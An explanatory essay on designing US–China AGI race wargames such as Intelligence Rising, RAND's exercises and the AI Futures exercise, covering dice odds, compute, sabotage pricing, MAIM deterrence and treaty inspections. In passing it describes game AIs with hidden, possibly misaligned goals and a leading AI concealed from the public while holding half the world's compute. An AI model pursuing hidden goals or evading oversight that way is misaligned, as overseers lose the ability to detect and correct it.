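The facilitator could also choose the last turn in advance and keep it secret, but players can usually guess it from the finishing time on the invitation. To prevent this, some sessions would have to end well before the advertised time, which may annoy people who travelled to attend.

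### How long a session needs to be

More turns, longer negotiations and more careful rulings lengthen a session. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that games produce more detailed information when organisers spend longer planning and playing them, but that the extra detail isn't always worth the time. Their 43 games took almost 200 hours, while the 52 Day After sessions that Girven counted took about 104. RAND kept the Day After sessions short so it could repeat the exercise with many different groups.

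Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten Intelligence Rising have failed. However, one person who played both an AI Futures exercise of more than six hours and a 90-minute megagame with about 40 players and three rounds thought they had learned roughly as much from each. The same player complained that in both games the facilitator had too little time to judge more creative strategies properly. Longer games may not help much if the facilitator still has to rush decisions.

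A short session can also end before late developments play out. In the megagame, the three people who played the public did little for two rounds except worry and complain. In the third they tried to overthrow the US government, and the game ended before anyone found out whether they had succeeded.

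## How AI progress is modelled

Besides a schedule, a game needs a rule for how much the AI improves each turn. This rule largely determines when AGI can arrive and who can build it.

### What players spend

An AI company needs researchers, data, money, and compute to train and run its models. The simplest way to model AI progress is to ignore these constraints. In *The Endgame*, the 90-minute megagame described earlier, a company could release a new model just by announcing it, subject only to the game master's discretion. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer who attended a playtest, reports that players couldn't tell whether they were allowed to build chip factories in the Texas desert, or whether they could do something else in the same turn. The essay proposes limiting companies with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and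 capital.

The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising gave each organisation units of AI "talent", while later versions use a single number to cover researchers, data and compute. The designers started with talent because they had watched top researchers gather at DeepMind, where each breakthrough attracted more of them. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw compute as a dominant source of advantage, and they created a separate rule for it at a player's request. Teams can also use their actions to gain capacity. In past games, for example, the US government team has issued more visas to AI researchers, and the Tencent team has funded university scholarships.

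A single number for AI capacity is easy to track, but it can obscure a shortage of one input. Suppose the United States has six units of talent and six of compute, while China has six of talent and three of compute. If the designer adds them up, China has nine units against twelve, or three-quarters of American capacity, and can make up for missing chips by hiring more people. If every project needs one unit of each, China can run only three projects against six, and new recruits would have no chips to work with. Real AI development probably falls somewhere between these two models, but a designer who wants to include chip export controls has to choose how talent and compute combine, because the controls reduce China's supply of chips but not of researchers.

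Compute consists of a stock of existing chips and a flow of new ones. In one session of the AI Futures exercise, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. For example, if the world has 100 units of compute and produces five more each month, a month's production is 5% of the stock. If an attack destroys 80 units, the same production is 25% of what remains, and whoever controls the factories can catch up quickly.

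### Intelligence Rising's technology tree

Avin and colleagues added rules for AI research that centre on a technology tree, a chart showing which technologies a team needs before it can attempt others. Each turn, a team divides its talent between research, which leads to new technologies, and development, which turns known technologies into products and capabilities. It can run each project openly or in secret. The team then rolls one die for each unit of talent on the project.

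Successful research unlocks the next technologies on the chart and the products that depend on them. Each product has a card that lists the technology it requires and its effects on the game. Some products bring in money, and some increase a company's research capacity, so that it can roll more dice next turn. Products can also cause "concerns", which are harmful side effects that teams can try to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early. Governments that fall behind in the game therefore do so partly because of its design.

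The first technology tree offered too many choices. As new capabilities appeared, some players picked projects at random or took the first one that seemed good enough, while others chose a distant technology and worked directly towards it. Avin and colleagues thought real decision-makers might respond in the same ways if AI speeds up research. Still, the later version is much simpler, with one lane for language and models of the world and another for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. AI advances through four levels. At the fourth, teams can build either AGI, which the game defines as a single agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that together can do similar work.

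### What the dice do

Avin and colleagues don't give the number that a team has to roll, so the rule in this example is invented. Suppose that a project succeeds if any of its dice shows a six. One die misses with probability 5/6, so n dice all miss with probability (5/6)ⁿ, and the project succeeds with probability

1 − (5/6)ⁿ.

Now let a leader with six dice and a follower with four attempt the same technology. The leader has a 67% chance of success and the follower 52%. One turn can end in four ways:

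| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 34% |
| Only the leader succeeds | 32% |
| Only the follower succeeds | 17% |
| Neither succeeds | 16% |

(The figures add up to 99% because of rounding.) The leader has 50% more dice than the follower, but the most likely result is a tie.

Ties are common largely because turns are long. If both teams keep trying until at least one succeeds, there is a 41% chance that both succeed in the same turn. Suppose this turn covers two years and the designer splits it into two one-year turns, with three dice for the leader and two for the follower in each. Each team's chance of success over the two years stays the same, but the chance of a tie falls to 22%. With monthly turns and odds scaled in the same way, it is about 2%. A game with two-year turns would record a tie even if one country finished 20 months before the other, which could be long enough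 to decide the race.

The two-year turns may be one reason teams in Intelligence Rising so often reach the most advanced AI together. Another is that a published breakthrough lets every company attempt the next step. Neither is much evidence about whether a real race would be close.

The number of sixes required also affects strategy. Under the invented rule, the first die adds 17 percentage points to a project's chance of success and the seventh adds less than 6, which helps the follower. Teams also do better by spreading their talent, because six dice on one project produce an average of 0.67 successes, while three dice on each of two projects produce 0.84. If a project needs two sixes, teams do better by concentrating their talent, because six dice on one project then average 0.26 successes and splitting them gives 0.15. The leader's chance also becomes twice the follower's, at 26% against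 13%. A designer who believes that breakthroughs require large, concentrated teams should therefore require two sixes.

Players can also attack rivals to reduce the number of dice they roll. In one online session, China attacked Alphabet to stop its AGI research. Alphabet had only one unit of talent left for its final attempt, which failed. Under the one-six rule, going from six dice to one would cut the chance of success from 67% to 17%.

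### Three ways to set the pace

Even when players' investments drive progress, the designers do much to determine when AGI arrives. Suppose a tree has four levels, each level needs one success under the one-six rule, and a team can attempt one level per turn. With two-year turns, AGI can't arrive in less than eight years, however much anyone spends. A team that always rolls six dice has a 46% chance of reaching it within five turns and an 82% chance within seven. Intelligence Rising covers between 10 and 14 years, which is five to seven turns of this length, so playing two more turns could nearly double the chance of AGI.

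In Intelligence Rising, AI advances faster than the designers' own median estimates. The designers wanted players to consider that AI might progress faster than expected, and a shorter timeline also kept world politics familiar. The pace proved more accurate than they had expected, though they hadn't intended it as a forecast and hadn't specifically anticipated ChatGPT.

Investment by players also can't be the only source of progress, because there are more companies in the world than teams in the game. In the online session with the attack on Alphabet, all four teams agreed to stop most research into more capable AI. They expected this to freeze the game, until the facilitator explained that companies without players would carry on. Without that rule, two companies could have halted AI development worldwide.

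Organisers can instead fix the timeline. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players first receive intelligence that China has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a threshold that it claims represents AGI. Predd and colleagues ran this scenario six times. Players often recommended more investment, looser energy regulations and access to classified data for AI labs, but none of this could bring the American company's announcement forward. Fixing the timeline lets organisers compare how different groups respond to the same news. The scenario also assumes that AGI, or at least a serious claim to it, could arrive within about a year.

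Players don't have to believe a game's claim about AI progress. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected a lasting advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

A fixed date for AGI can determine which strategies appear to work. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame*, an account of the version for animal advocates, describes a game that began in January 2029. After the second of four rounds, players learned that American labs had developed AGI. Animal rights advocates had organised a strike by vegan employees at an AI company, and it worked briefly. Once AGI arrived, the company no longer needed the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. If AGI had come two rounds later,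 the strike might have looked like a model for other campaigns.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Designers can also let AI's own contribution to research determine how fast AI progresses. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI becomes more useful for AI research than the best human researchers, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The exercise Adler played followed the scenario's pace, so players largely received the effects of AI-accelerated research as a schedule the forecasters had already worked out.

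To put the feedback into the game's rules, a designer needs to know how much a better AI speeds up research. Kwa (2026) describes a small exercise that offers a rough starting point. Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, played themselves for two simulated days. They pretended to have AIs with a "time horizon" of about 200 hours, which means that the AIs succeed half the time at tasks that take a human 200 hours. This was about 17 times the horizon of the real AIs of February 2026. Most participants guessed that they were working three to five times as fast as they would have with the real ones. For the lower guess, Kwa gives a formula. If H is the time horizon and H₀ is the horizon at the start,

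speed-up = (H/H₀)^0.39.

To turn this into a game rule, suppose that the time horizon would double every four months if research stayed at its starting speed. Each doubling makes research 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 3.1 months. The fivefold guess gives an exponent of about 0.57 and an even faster rise:

| Effect of 17 times the horizon | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
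|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 16.0 months |
| Three times as fast | 4.0, 3.1, 2.3, 1.8 | 11.2 months |
| Five times as fast | 4.0, 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 | 9.7 months |

If the players continue, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 17 months with the threefold guess, or 12 months with the fivefold one. This is impossible, so the designer has to add a limit. One option is to assume that research gets harder as AI improves. If each doubling needs 31% more work than the last, this cancels the speed-up in the threefold case, and the horizon again doubles every four months. The same feedback can therefore produce explosive or steady growth, depending on how quickly research gets harder, which nobody can measure precisely.

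Bottlenecks are another limit. Kwa imagines a future METR project that takes about 42 days, in which AI agents do only about eight hours of work. The rest goes to people, experiments and reviews, so an infinitely fast AI would save less than a day. But Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher in the exercise, thought AI could also reduce these delays by predicting what reviewers would say or how an experiment would turn out. The researchers could then improve their work before sending it off. AI companies have their own bottlenecks, such as the compute for large experiments, which players in a game could fight over or regulate.

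The METR figures are guesses by people imagining a technology they didn't have, and they concern testing AI rather than building it. Kwa would like to run a version about AI research. Until there are better numbers, designers could play the same scenario with weak and strong feedback and see which of the players' decisions change.

### Safety work

In Intelligence Rising, safety research competes with everything else for the same resources. Under the one-six rule, a leader who moves two of six dice to safety reduces its chance of a breakthrough from 67% to 52%. A follower who puts all four of its dice into capabilities has the same chance, so the leader loses its entire advantage. This makes the conflict between safety and speed clear but may exaggerate it, because some safety work also improves the product. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell.

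The game also lets teams share safety work, which tempts each team to leave it to the others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that sharing may not be enough, because a lab might overlook published safety research, lack the skill to apply it, or have no time to adapt it to a system it wasn't designed for. A designer could represent this by requiring a team to use one die to adopt another team's safety work.

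At the end of Intelligence Rising, each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls separately for its safety, and the game ends badly if any of these systems is unsafe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the game ends well 80% of the time with one deployment, 64% with two and 51% with three. Long turns produce more ties, so they can also produce more disasters.

Other designs use a hidden level of risk. The AI Futures exercise does this by randomly drawing the goals of its AI player. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes that each new model earns money for its developer but might be dangerous. If the risk were 5% per model, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one dangerous AI among ten models, even if each release seemed worth the risk on its own. Safety spending could reduce the risk or give the company a better estimate of it. Designers should specify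 which, because a company that has only measured a risk still has to decide whether to stop.

Some games do not model safety work. Players of Two Moonshots argued about safety, and those most worried about it were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. But the session ends with their recommendation, so nobody learns whether the AGI was safe. This omission is reasonable in a two-hour exercise about a government's first response. In a longer game, it would set the danger of racing (d in the earlier prisoner's dilemma) to zero, removing one of the players' main reasons to hold back.

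### Starting a game in late 2026

Organisers first decide how close anyone is to AGI when the game begins. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, describes four phases in which a game could open: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. An early start gives players time for treaties and export controls, while a later one pushes them towards emergency measures. CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can clearly observe AGI's arrival, so organisers may want to leave players unsure which phase they are in.

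The designer must also decide how much China wants AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. Organisers should therefore tell players that a Chinese crash programme like the one in Two Moonshots is an assumption. They could compare it with a version in which China focuses on using less advanced AI. CNAS also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which is a good reason to keep Intelligence Rising's separation between research and products. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, so the game should include a channel that players can use, neglect or close.

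The gap between American and Chinese models is easiest to use in a game if the designer measures it in months. For several tests, the designer can look up when each country's best model first reached a given score. Private models may be further ahead, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that AI research has become so secretive that outsiders may have a flawed picture, so a range is safer than a single figure. A six-month gap equals six turns in a monthly game but only a quarter of a turn in Intelligence Rising, where it would have no effect unless the leader got extra dice.

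To model compute, the designer needs each country's current stock, its yearly additions and what it can rent abroad. Export controls mainly affect the additions, so their effect grows over time. Suppose China has 30 units and would add 15 a year without controls but only five with them. After one year, it has 35 units instead of 45, or 22% fewer. After four years, it has 50 instead of 90, or 44% fewer. The rules should also let China respond. In the Sentient Futures game, China responded to tighter US controls by expanding its own chip production and making a deal with the European Union for components.

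Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) lets a follower catch up without matching the leader's research. A simple rule would let the Chinese company close a quarter of the gap to the best American model each turn, but only if that model is publicly available. An eight-month gap would then shrink to six months in one turn. The American company would have to choose between selling its best model and protecting its lead, and the US government might want a say.

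All these figures need dates because they will soon be out of date. When the METR researchers played, the best real AIs had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Kwa expected 200 hours within 12 to 18 months, which implies a doubling every three to four and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would be roughly 60 to 120 hours by December 2026, and a game that still used the 12-hour figure from February would understate it by a factor of five to ten. Kwa has considered a 50-hour version to help METR plan its next quarter, but notes that it would have to be played before it became obsolete.

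The choice of actors in a game can also become outdated. Intelligence Rising included Microsoft mainly because the company had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that small startups were leading the most innovative work, but their game still centred on big firms and introduced startups only as occasional shocks. However, keeping the core rules much the same for nearly four years made the game's 43 sessions easier to compare. Organisers who update the starting position can preserve some of this comparability by occasionally running the old version with a new group.

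## What players can do to each other: deals, pressure and attack

The designer decides how far apart the two countries start, and players then try to change that gap by speeding up their own research or slowing down a rival's. The rules determine how they can do this, how often, and what they must give up to do it.

### Fixed menus and free-form actions

At one extreme, players choose from a list. *Red Kraken*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes a cyber game about a Taiwan crisis in 2027. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread across ten targets, including ports, airports and freight rail. People played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. With a list, an organiser can count how different groups spent their tokens.

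At the other extreme, players write down whatever they want to do, and a facilitator decides whether it is possible. This allows moves the designer never thought of, such as the strike by vegan employees in the Sentient Futures game. It also favours players who know what governments and companies can really do, and it makes sessions harder to compare. If one group bombs a data centre and another doesn't, the second group may have rejected the idea or not thought of it.

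A menu solves that problem but creates another, because players tend to treat its options as suggestions. If four of the ten actions on a menu are attacks, a player who picks two different actions at random will choose at least one attack two times out of three. A high rate of attacks might therefore be due more to the menu than to the players. One compromise is to offer a short menu with a blank space at the end for other actions, and to record how often players fill it in.

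Intelligence Rising is somewhere in the middle. Each team can invent its own actions, but it gets only two per turn, and for each one the facilitator deducts from the team's budget or from one of its powers, such as soft power. The deductions allow a missile strike to use up more of a team's resources than a recruitment drive. The two-action limit stops a rich government from doing twenty things at once, which its leaders wouldn't have time for.

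Designers also have to decide whether players can save unspent budget for later turns. If they can, a team may hoard it for one large attack on the last turn, when nobody can respond.

### The usual moves

*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* divides state actions into regulatory moves, which range from research grants to nationalising AI labs, and geopolitical moves, which include trade, diplomacy and war. A game can easily include too many actors for these moves to give each of them enough to do. *The Endgame* originally included the European Union, but the designer removed it after its players apparently found little to do.

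Most games about a US–China race offer some version of these moves:

| Move | Main effect | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Reduce a rival's supply of new chips | Smuggle chips, build factories or threaten Taiwan |
| Recruiting a rival's researchers | Moves talent from one side to the other | Raise salaries or restrict travel |
| Regulation | Slows a country's own companies and may make their AI safer | Lobby, move abroad or hide research |
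| Nationalisation | Gives a government control of a company's staff and compute | Staff resign; the rival suspects a military project |
| Treaty | Limits what both sides may do | Cheat, or ask for inspections |
| Cyber sabotage | Delays a project, perhaps without the victim noticing | Improve security or retaliate in kind |
| Military strike | Destroys data centres or chip factories | Strike back |

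Recruiting a rival's talent is stronger than it looks, because the rival loses what the recruiter gains. If the United States has six units of talent and China has four, blocking China from gaining a fifth leaves the gap at two, but the gap disappears if China recruits one American unit. If both moves require the same resources, recruitment is the better choice.

Governments use regulation and nationalisation on their own companies rather than on their rival. A rule that slows only American labs helps China, so a US player has little reason to choose it unless the Chinese player accepts a similar rule or the danger of unsafe AI is large. Domestic policy can therefore lead players to negotiate with their rival.

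### Breakwater

RAND built Breakwater to examine the most dangerous of these actions. The game explores how the AI rivalry between the US and China could become unstable. Its 2026 report, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, presents the results as initial observations, so they are better suited to suggesting what to test next than to estimating how likely a war is.

With only one player per country, it is relatively easy to trace an attack back to a decision. If two players go to war, the cause must lie in what they wanted, believed or were allowed to do. But having one player per country also removes many of the ways real governments might enter a war unintentionally or decide against one through internal debate.

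Root's mathematical models are separate from Breakwater but have the same two actors. The simplest is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might bring), repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play has this effect even though it often helps rivals cooperate, as in the earlier example with the random ending.

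Root's method would also work in tabletop games. An organiser could have some pairs play without strikes, others with strikes, and a third set with both strikes and wonder weapons. If the pairs with strikes also became less willing to sign treaties, having the option to attack would seem to do harm even in games where nobody used it. The organiser would need quite a lot of pairs to see this, since two cautious players can make almost any version peaceful.

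### How to price an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. A game can include both motives, with the leader attacking to protect its lead or the follower attacking to avoid losing. In either case, the designer needs to set the delay an attack causes, its chance of failure, the likely retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

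The delay depends on how much the attack destroys and how quickly the victim can rebuild. Suppose research speed is proportional to compute. If an attack destroys a share s of a country's compute and the country replaces it all after B months, the project loses

delay = s × B,

provided that it wouldn't have finished before then. Say the United States is 12 months from AGI and China is 18 months away. China destroys half of the American compute, and the United States needs four months to rebuild. During those months it does two months' worth of research, so the attack delays it by two months and it still wins by four. To erase the whole lead, China would have to destroy 80% of the compute and keep it out of action for seven and a half months.

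Copies of the trained models may survive elsewhere, so a strike on data centres mostly delays a project, and the attacker needs a plan for using the extra time. Many players expect a successful strike to end the project, so a designer should explain this before anyone launches one.

Next, the designer can compare the attack's expected gain with its expected cost. Let p be the chance that the attack stops the rival from finishing first, and V the value of finishing first instead of second. Let a be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and R the damage from that retaliation. Finally, let e be the chance of a full war and W its cost. A player who would otherwise finish second gains from attacking if

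pV > aR + eW.

In an example with invented numbers, a strike has a 40% chance of working and finishing first is worth 100 points, so the expected gain is 40. The victim has a 75% chance of retaliating and doing 20 points of damage, for an expected loss of 15. War has a 10% chance of happening and would lose the attacker 200 points, which adds 20. The total expected loss is 35, so the strike is worthwhile. If the chance of war is 15%, the expected loss rises to 45 and the strike is a mistake. The strike breaks even when the chance of war is 12.5%.

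Nobody can estimate the probability of a US–China war precisely enough to tell 10% from 15%. Players may act aggressively if the designer uses the lower number and be deterred if the designer uses the higher one, so it makes sense to run the game with both.

The value of finishing first is just as uncertain. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military advantage of getting AGI first is easy to overstate. Armies adapt quickly in war, and AGI on the battlefield would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers difficult. If that is right, the designer should lower V. If V is 50 points, the strike's expected gain is only 20, and the strike isn't worthwhile even with a 10% risk of war.

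Smaller attacks need the same care because their risks add up. If each act of cyber sabotage has a 5% chance of starting a war, three of them have a combined chance of 14%, almost as high as a single strike with a 15% chance. A facilitator who judges each operation separately may call all three minor and miss the combined risk.

Designers have a reason to include strikes on data centres, because people have proposed them in real life. CNAS suggests that if China made a surprise breakthrough and was about to reach AGI first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres involved. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of what might follow. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributes the idea to a former Obama administration official. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in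 the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 is a partial precedent, but neither the UAE nor Bahrain could respond with nuclear weapons, as China could.

### Does the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack can also be stabilising. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and since every state knows this, none should try. Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* lists cyberattacks, insiders and the disruption of data centres among the possible means of sabotage.

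RAND researchers have been the proposal's most persistent critics. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues, as one of its central objections, that the threat isn't credible. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when it has little left to lose, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, against a nuclear power that hasn't attacked, to prevent something that might never happen. A leader would have good reasons not to carry out that threat, and the rival knows it. Mazarr calls the idea compelling but would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience than on threats of preventive war.

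Supporters can reply that this objection mostly applies to missiles. A state could begin with covert sabotage, which is less likely to start a war, and a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a race unattractive. The threat also needs time to work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that if the move to superintelligence takes months or years, China would probably be able to notice and respond. A sudden jump in capabilities could catch it unprepared, though IAPS would find such a jump surprising given fairly steady progress so far. But IAPS also argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because states can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks. If China felt its nuclear weapons kept it safe, it would have less reason to resort to sabotage.

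The previous example illustrates what the two camps disagree about. Suppose the United States gets 100 points if it races and succeeds, 0 if China stops it, and 65 if it holds back. Racing then scores worse on average than holding back once the chance of successful sabotage is above 35%. A Chinese strike with a 40% chance of success would therefore deter the United States, if Washington believed China would carry it out. But with a 15% risk of war, China would lose more than it gained by striking, so Washington has no reason to believe China would strike.

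Suppose China can launch a covert cyberattack with a 25% chance of success. The United States identifies the attacker 40% of the time, and the risk of war is 3%. The expected cost to China is 14 points (8 from being identified and 6 from the risk of war), against an expected gain of 25. The threat is therefore credible, but a 25% chance of success is too low to deter the United States. If China can try twice, its chance of success rises to 44%, and MAIM works. But if the United States improves its security after the first attempt and cuts the second attempt's chance of success to 10%, trying again would gain China only 10 points at a cost of 14, so China would stop after one attempt and the United States would race.

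Whether MAIM works in this game therefore depends on how quickly a victim can improve its defences. That is partly an empirical question about computer security, but a designer can easily decide it by accident when writing the rules for cyberattacks.

Each view of MAIM leads to different rules. A designer who agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would make large AI projects hard to hide, make sabotage easy and repeatable, and let players issue warnings before they act. A designer who agrees with the RAND critics would make the threatening player decide again when the moment comes, while facing the full risk of war. Neither should make sabotage automatic once a project passes some threshold. Automatic sabotage would deter players, but only by removing the threatening player's chance to back down, and whether that player would back down is the point in dispute.

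Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would add a third rule. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. In a game, players could pay to spread their compute over more sites. If this reduced the share an attack destroys from 80% to 40%, the seven-and-a-half-month outage from the earlier example would delay the project by three months instead of six, and a rival would have less reason to attack. Spreading compute would also weaken MAIM, because the threat of sabotage does less to deter a country from racing if it can survive the attack.

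### Agreements that players can break

In many games, a treaty is just a verbal agreement between players. It affects play only if the rules establish what each side has promised, how the other can check, and what happens if one cheats.

A deal should set terms that a facilitator can check by counting, such as "No project may use more than three units of compute." If the promise is as vague as "both sides will develop AI responsibly," players will be arguing in the next turn about whether it has been kept. The deal should also give the weaker side a reason to sign. A freeze on research preserves the leader's advantage, and Axios notes that governments in Intelligence Rising sometimes resort to military action when they see themselves falling behind. The leader may therefore have to offer something in return, such as chips or access to its products.

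To check a promise, players need inspections. Suppose inspectors find a secret project 40% of the time in each turn. They miss it with probability 0.6, so they miss it three times in a row with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. The chance that they find it within three turns is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

How large does the penalty have to be? Let G be what a cheat gains by finishing the project, F the penalty for being caught first, and d the chance of detection before the end. Cheating doesn't pay if dF is greater than (1 − d)G. The penalty therefore depends heavily on how long the project takes:

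| Turns needed to finish | Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 150% of the gain |
| 2 | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 87% | 15% |

If AI research speeds up and a secret project takes one turn instead of three, the penalty must be more than five times as large to deter cheating with the same inspectors. A treaty that was safe at the start of the game can therefore fail later, even if no player's goals change.

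The 78% figure also assumes that each inspection's chance of success is independent of earlier results. If half of all secret projects are at sites inspectors never visit, and inspectors find the other half 80% of the time in each turn, the chance of detection in the first turn is still 40%, but within three turns it is only about 50%. More visits to the same sites would hardly help, and the players would do better to negotiate access to more sites. A designer can represent this by having the cheating player secretly choose a location that inspectors must search to find the project.

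Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest country. If both countries are honest and each has a 5% chance of being falsely accused each turn, there is a 26% chance that at least one is accused within three turns. The rules should let the accused player respond before any penalty applies, perhaps by opening the site to a second inspection.

Designers must also decide who imposes the penalty. An automatic fine is simple, but like an automatic rule for sabotage, it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because it assumes that enforcement works. If the other players have to impose sanctions themselves, at some cost to their own economies, they may overlook the violation, and a player who is considering cheating will take this into account.

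Some experts doubt that familiar kinds of arms control suit AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, includes this criticism and a proposal for an "AI cartel" instead. In a game, the United States and China could form a cartel by agreeing on which models and chips to sell to everyone else. Each would then be tempted to sell more than it had promised, which is how ordinary cartels tend to break down.

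Players could also start with a more modest deal. AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). That month, American and Chinese experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI that interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). If that happened, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

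A wargame could let the two players agree, before the game starts, to consult each other before retaliating for any cyberattack. After an attack, the victim can keep the agreement and give the accused player two minutes to explain, or break it and strike back at once. The delay may prevent a war if the accused player is innocent, but it gives a guilty player two extra minutes before the victim responds. Both players know this when they decide whether to sign.

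## What each side knows and what it can hide

An agreement to wait two minutes before retaliating is only useful if the victim doesn't know who attacked. Chess players would have no need for one, since both of them can see the whole board. In a game about AGI, a player may be unsure how far the rival has got, what the rival wants, how near AGI is, and whether the player's own AI is safe. Designers create each of these unknowns in a different way:

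| Unknown | How the game creates it | Who knows the truth during play |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's progress | Private research and secret actions | The rival and the facilitator |
| The rival's intentions | Secret goals | The rival and whoever wrote the role |
| How near AGI is | A hidden threshold | The facilitator |
| Whether one's own AI is safe | A fact that the facilitator keeps until the debrief | The facilitator, and the AI's player if there is one |

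The unknowns in the last column limit what espionage can achieve. A spy in Beijing can learn how many researchers are working on a project, but not how many breakthroughs it still needs to reach AGI, because nobody in Beijing knows.

A rival's products can be a poor guide to its progress. In one session of the AI Futures exercise, the public had no access to the leading AI for part of the game. That AI had nearly half of the world's compute and was far ahead of all the others.

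Intentions are fairly easy to guess in Intelligence Rising because the briefing gives all four teams the same routes to victory. In *AGI development role playing game*, a guide to a variant for 8 to 20 players, the organisers write separate goals, resources and weaknesses for each of four groups and hide each group's from the others. A Chinese team that only wants to avoid American domination might then make the same early moves as one that wants to dominate, such as buying chips and hiring researchers, and the American players would have to guess which they were facing.

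To hide how near AGI is, a facilitator could secretly draw a number from six to ten and rule that a team reaches AGI when it has that many research successes. A team's sixth success would have a 20% chance of producing AGI. If it didn't, the chance would rise to 25% for the seventh, 33% for the eighth, 50% for the ninth and 100% for the tenth. An American player who knew that China had seven successes still couldn't tell whether the eighth would produce AGI. Real intelligence agencies may have the same difficulty. Mazarr doubts that they could judge a rival's AI progress reliably enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

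A wargame can settle whether a player's own AI is safe and hide the answer, or leave it undecided until later in play. In the AI Futures exercise, a draw at the start sets the AI's goals, so a good enough test could expose a misaligned AI. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll determines whether the AI is safe only after a team has deployed it, so earlier tests cannot reveal the answer. Designers who want players to take safety testing seriously should decide early whether the AI is safe and keep the answer hidden until the debrief.

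### Publishing, hiding and stealing research

In Intelligence Rising, secret research protects a lead because competitors can't build on a breakthrough they haven't seen. It can also prevent an attack. In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned of the leader's project through published research or espionage, then attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. Secrecy also lets a team break its promises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty against developing more capable AI until all the safety research was complete, then continuing in secret.

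But secrecy has drawbacks. A lab can't use a secret breakthrough to attract top researchers. Other teams can't use safety research they haven't seen, so some may approach the most advanced AI with far less safety work than others. Rivals who can't see a lab's progress may also assume the worst about it.

Players build up armies in public, but they can often build up cyber power through private actions. The facilitators found that military build-ups could be less destabilising than cyber ones, and suggest this may be because they are easier to see.

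Secrets are also hard to keep. Stealing a trained model or the methods behind it was one of the most common events in the 43 games. Governments hacked companies and sometimes bribed their employees. The outcome of a hack depends on each side's cyber power and on dice. A company and a government can use an action to combine their defences, but an unlucky roll can still let a hack succeed.

Suppose each attempt at theft succeeds 30% of the time. If one rival tries every turn, a secret has a 49% chance of lasting two turns. If two rivals each try every turn, the chance is 24%.

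A team whose research is copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe players who realized late in the game that all their work might have been wasted because they had neglected security. By then, one alliance often had the better AI while the other had the better hackers, and a theft on the final turn could change who was ahead.

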